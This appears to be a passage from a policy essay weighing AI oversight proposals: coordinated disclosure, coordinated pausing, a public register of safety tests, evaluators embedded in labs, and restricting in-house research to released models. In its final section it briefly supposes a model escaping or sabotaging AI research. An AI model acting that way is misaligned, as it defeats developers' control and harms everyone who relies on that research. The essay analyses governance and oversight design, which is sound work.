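*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential clearinghouse for dangerous discoveries. A developer, evaluator or other researcher who found that a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon would report it to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the government agencies and companies best able to respond. The proposal is based on the practice of telling a software company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

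This would supply the link to defenders that the state laws lack. It would also create a collection of reports on dangers that nobody has fixed yet, which foreign spies would want to steal. Giving each defender only the information it needs would reduce the damage from a leak. For instance, a company that makes DNA needs to know which orders to refuse, but not which AI model exposed the problem or how its developer trained it. Some dangers can't be fixed quickly, and an early warning about those mostly gives defenders more time.

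*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that rival developers should learn when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer would pause some of its research, and the others would pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions. The arrangement could range from voluntary to legally required, and in one version a single auditor would test every participant's models.

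If everyone stopped, a rival couldn't use the warning to catch up, so this proposal addresses that worry better than exchanging information alone would. But it gives each firm a strong reason to cheat, and a firm outside the agreement could carry on while the others waited. A firm might also exaggerate a danger to hold back its competitors. A shared auditor could check the original claim and whether the participants had stopped, but it couldn't do much about a foreign firm that never joined.

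Antitrust law is another obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge, because competitors may break it by agreeing to stop developing a product. Sharing information without a promise to pause is easier. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement helps the companies protect themselves, but customers and the public don't see the information exchanged.

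### A register of tests

None of these laws requires a developer to announce a test before it knows the result. A public report must summarise the assessments made under the developer's framework, but readers can't tell how many other tests the developer ran and left out. A register of tests could work much like a clinical trial registry. Before a major safety test, the developer would record the model, the method, and what result would count as a failure. Afterwards, it would have to add the result or explain why it had abandoned the test.

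Registering every experiment would be impractical, but developers could be required to register only the tests they want to cite in a system card or a report to a regulator. If competitors could learn too much from an entry, the developer could publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did with software flaws, and reveal the text later.

A developer could still run the test privately and register it only after learning that the model would pass. An auditor with access to the computing logs might catch this, but only by looking for it. A register could also discourage testing, as a duty to publish results can, so the law would need to require a short list of tests.

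New York may be able to try this without passing another law. The New York State Senate text lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, although a developer might challenge the scope of that power in court.

### Evaluators inside the firm

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that safety testing still depended on developers choosing to work with outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In a June essay, Amodei had called earlier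 measures "not enough".

Placing evaluators inside a firm reduces the asymmetry more than any current law does, because the evaluators would see private models whether or not the firm planned to sell them. It also gives more people access to valuable secrets. Having evaluators work on the firm's own equipment, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, reduces the risk of a leak. But a firm that controls the equipment and what evaluators can publish may be able to hide an embarrassing result. A law could let the firm keep technical details secret while guaranteeing the evaluators' right to report their conclusions to a regulator.

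Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", the charge being that a leading company wants rules that will hold back its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related criticism of Amodei's September essay from a different political position. Karpf supports regulation and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the head of the company winning the race should decide how to slow it.

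Parts of the plan could well favour Anthropic. Suppose that hosting evaluators and preparing reports costs $10 million a year regardless of a firm's size. A firm with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Large companies also have more influence over how legislators write the rules. In Illinois, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, about auditors' qualifications, the contents of audits and the protection of proprietary information.

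Other parts of the plan would probably hurt Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company with strong private models has the most to lose from having to wait before using them for research and from having to show them to evaluators. It is therefore more useful to judge each rule separately than to accept or reject the plan because of who proposed it. Exempting small firms that don't build frontier models would reduce the first problem. Having a public body choose the evaluators and write the tests would reduce the second, as long as the companies didn't control that body too.

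### Using only released models for research

Brinton's simpler rule would let developers use only released models for their own research. Outsiders could then probe any model that was helping to build its successor. To use its best model in-house, a developer would have to release it and accept the publicity if the model misbehaved.

The burden on a developer depends on how far its private models are ahead of its released ones. Anthropic's lead was a little over three months of progress, so the rule might set its researchers' tools back by only slightly more than the wait Amodei proposed, unless the company released its models sooner.

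Earlier release is also the biggest danger of Brinton's rule. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it. The rule would have barred the company from using the model for research unless it put the model on public sale, and a less cautious developer might have sold it. A supporter could reply that a model too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use for AI research. That reply is persuasive if the worry is that the model will escape or sabotage the research, but less so if the worry is criminal use, since trained staff working under supervision are a much smaller risk than the public.

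The rule would also need to define a released model. If releasing a filtered version such as Claude Fable 5.1 were enough, staff could work with an unfiltered model that outsiders had never tested. If it weren't, developers would have to either remove filters that protect the public or apply them to their own researchers, even for safety research that requires dangerous answers. Either way, developers would need an exemption for testing, because they have to test a model before releasing it. But a firm could describe much of its ordinary research as testing.

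If only one country adopted the rule, it would slow its own developers, while foreign developers could still use their best private models. Foreign firms that sell there might comply to keep their customers, but verifying this would require access to each company's internal records of which model did what work. An evaluator with that access could also report on the private models without requiring their release.
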